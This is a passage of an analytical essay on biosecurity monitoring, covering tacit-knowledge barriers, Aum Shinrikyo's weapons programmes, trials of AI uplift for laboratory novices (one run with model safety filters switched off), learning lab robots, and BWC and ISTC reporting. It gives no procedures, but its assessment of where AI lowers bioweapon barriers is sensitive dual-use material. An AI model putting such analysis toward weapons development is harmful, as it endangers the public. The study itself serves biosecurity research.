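Jia and colleagues, who work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, think people rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They object that the term lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is an obstacle for novices, but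 argue that the simplest forms of misuse require only the basic skills.

The two sides partly have different projects in mind. A state that wants a reliable weapon for its armed forces would need the expert judgement that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes, so following a few hundred specialists might reveal it. An attacker who would accept a much less reliable weapon could recruit from the hundreds of thousands of people who do routine laboratory work, so following the specialists would be useless.

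### Aum Shinrikyo's graduates

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had both biologists and chemists, but only the chemists succeeded. On 20 March 1995 the cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. The attack injured more than 5,500 people and eventually killed thirteen, according to Zanders (2016) in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls Aum's biological weapons programme the most extensive yet found outside a government, but it failed repeatedly and is not known to have made anyone ill.

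Aum found its scientists among students and graduates of good Japanese universities. Seiichi Endo, its lead biologist, had been a graduate student at Kyoto University, and Masami Tsuchiya, its main chemist, had a master's degree from the University of Tsukuba. Relatives noticed when young people left to join, and some families hired a lawyer, Tsutsumi Sakamoto. In 1989 cult members murdered him, his wife and their baby son. But the families were complaining about a religious sect, and the authorities apparently did not ask why it wanted scientists.

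The evidence that eventually pointed to weapons was chemical. In June 1994 Aum released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people, but the police at first suspected a local resident. On 1 January 1995, eleven weeks before the Tokyo attack, the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun reported that investigators had found traces of a sarin by-product near the cult's compound. Much of what outsiders know about the biological work comes from testimony after the arrests. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011) reconstructed the programme in *Aum Shinrikyo*, partly from extensive interviews with key members, some of them on death row.

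Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thinks chemical weapons are more accessible to terrorists than biological ones. A trained chemist can follow a recipe, he said when he presented the report, but a biologist needs a "hands-on feel" for growing bacteria (CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument, and she uses Aum as one of her cases. Aum is only one group, and a very strange one, but NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* gives it great weight as evidence because there are so few cases to study.

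A watch list of established specialists would have missed Endo, who had never become one. His inexperience may help explain why he failed, in which case missing him would have done little harm. Missing someone like him would do more harm if AI could supply the experience he lacked.

### Trials with novices

Two trials have tested whether AI can do this in a real laboratory. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience to complete a common three-day procedure. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Three of the five with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a random split of the same ten people would favour the AI group by at least that much about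 a quarter of the time.

The researchers had first tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk. It kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model seemed to solve that problem, but its long answers slowed people down.

The second trial was much larger. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that stood in for stages of advanced virology, and had to work out the methods themselves. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety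 filters switched off.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and usually got further before failing. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it did not show that AI was useless. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that novices learn some manual skills best by watching someone do them.

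A later analysis found that bad advice was also part of the problem. In one task, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but only 12 succeeded, which suggested clumsy laboratory work. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models, and found that only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the practical stage could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

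The higher figure may overstate what novices can do, because the 29 who ended up with a workable plan were probably more capable than the rest. But the models in the trial made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit. The 2025 trial is a poor guide to what a novice could do with the models of late 2026.

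AI has already made a bigger difference to work on paper or at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The review describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI multiplied non-experts' odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology experiment by 4.7. The institute also reports that novices with AI have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, but gives no figures.

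A state would hire trained biologists, and neither laboratory trial tested them. For tracking, it matters more whether a competent biologist with AI could do without a rare specialist. If AI reduced the number of specialists in the earlier example from three to one, six of the 100 would go quiet instead of eight. The likelihood ratio would fall from 2.8 to about 1.2, and a 5% suspicion would rise only to about 6%.

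### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Automation could replace skilled laboratory work as well as expert advice, although laboratory robots were still limited in 2026. *LabVLA* (2026), a project that trains robots to handle laboratory equipment, did most of its testing in simulation. Its physical tests covered four benchtop tasks on one type of robot arm, and its developers say it is still far from a system that could be trusted with a real experiment.

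*BioAgent* (2026) describes a system that learns laboratory skills from human demonstrations and stores them for reuse. It started with no skills and learned 20 for its first task, which took 360 minutes of human participation. The second task required 24 skills. The system reused 17 unchanged, revised two and learned five, and human participation fell to 114 minutes.

People still had to teach the system, so tacit knowledge was still needed, but they did not have to repeat lessons it had already learned. If that carried over to rarer skills, a covert project could bring in a specialist for a short visit instead of recruiting one. The specialist would keep publishing and stay in the same job, and the only sign might be a trip. Inspectors could still look for unusual equipment purchases, but ordinary laboratories are buying robots too.

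### Paying scientists to stay visible

The International Science and Technology Center, the draft AI treaty's precedent for monitoring researchers, kept track of former Soviet weapons scientists by paying them. It supported tens of thousands of scientists and engineers in civilian research, with money mainly from the United States, the European Union and Japan. These researchers came from nuclear, chemical and missile work as well as biology, so far fewer were former germ-weapons specialists.

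The grants were meant to stop unpaid experts from selling their skills abroad, but they also produced good personnel records. An institute that wanted money had to name the people on a project and describe what they would do. The centre paid participants directly for the days they recorded, and its staff visited to check on progress. The governments backing the centre therefore learned who worked where and on what. The visits also let foreign scientists see laboratories that had been closed to them a few years earlier.

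The records were weakest for the people and laboratories under the most suspicion. A scientist could spend half the week on a grant and the other half on something else. The scheme did not reach people who had left for jobs abroad, and the Russian Defence Ministry kept its own biological laboratories closed. Finding a scientist on the payroll was therefore mildly reassuring, but little could be concluded from a scientist's absence. When Russia left the centre in 2015, foreign governments lost this source of information about Russian scientists.

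### Reports to the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so its members rely on reports that they send each other every year. The reports date from 1987, and their six forms have changed little since 1991. Under one form, states are encouraged to let biologists publish their results openly. The form on defence research covers more useful details about each laboratory, including its number of staff, its publication policy and a list of the papers it published that year.

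Daniel Feakes, who heads the convention's support unit, gave the latest figures at a meeting in August 2025 (United Nations, 2025). Members submitted a record 113 reports in 2024, and had submitted 102 by mid-August 2025, 14 more than at the same time a year earlier. The number of members that had never submitted one had fallen from 62 in 2020 to 35. About 65% of the 2025 reports were restricted to other governments. Feakes stressed that the reports are not a substitute for verification and were not designed to judge whether a state complies.

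Few governments seem to read other countries' BWC confidence-building reports closely. In a survey of about 60 national officials, 29% said they never looked at them, 30% said they hardly ever did, and 7% said they did so regularly. Shearer, Potter and colleagues also found in *BWC confidence-building measures* that doubts about accuracy and a lack of analysis limited the reports' value.

A missing report is weak evidence of a covert project. The convention has nearly 190 members, so about 40% of them did not report even in the record year. Even if states with secret programmes never reported, a missing report would be only about 2.5 times as likely from one of them as from any other state, which would raise a 5% suspicion to about 12%. But such a state would be more likely to send a false report, as the Soviet Union could have done by describing its weapons institutes as defensive.

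The lists of staff and papers could be more revealing if analysts compared them with the journals. Suppose a defence laboratory reports 40 scientists, but recent papers name 90 authors at its address. The extra names could belong to students, visitors or people who have left, just as DeepSeek's papers had more authors than the company had staff. But an analyst would know which laboratory to ask about and which people to ask for. It would be more worrying if the laboratory reported 90 scientists and only a handful ever published, although it could have lawful reasons for secrecy.

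There is no well-known case of analysts exposing an undeclared biological programme from its scientific papers. The methods used to infer a nuclear project's goal from a series of papers would be harder to apply to biology, because vaccine research and weapons research can produce the same papers for years. The papers Soviet institutes published were ambiguous in this way.

Members have been trying to strengthen the convention, including the yearly reports, but the talks have been slow. In December 2025 their annual meeting opened and closed on the same day after Russia raised procedural objections (CBW Events, *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations*, 2025). A working group had until December 2026 to finish its report, but it was still revising the draft when its second-to-last session ended in August (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and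 some reflections*, 2026).
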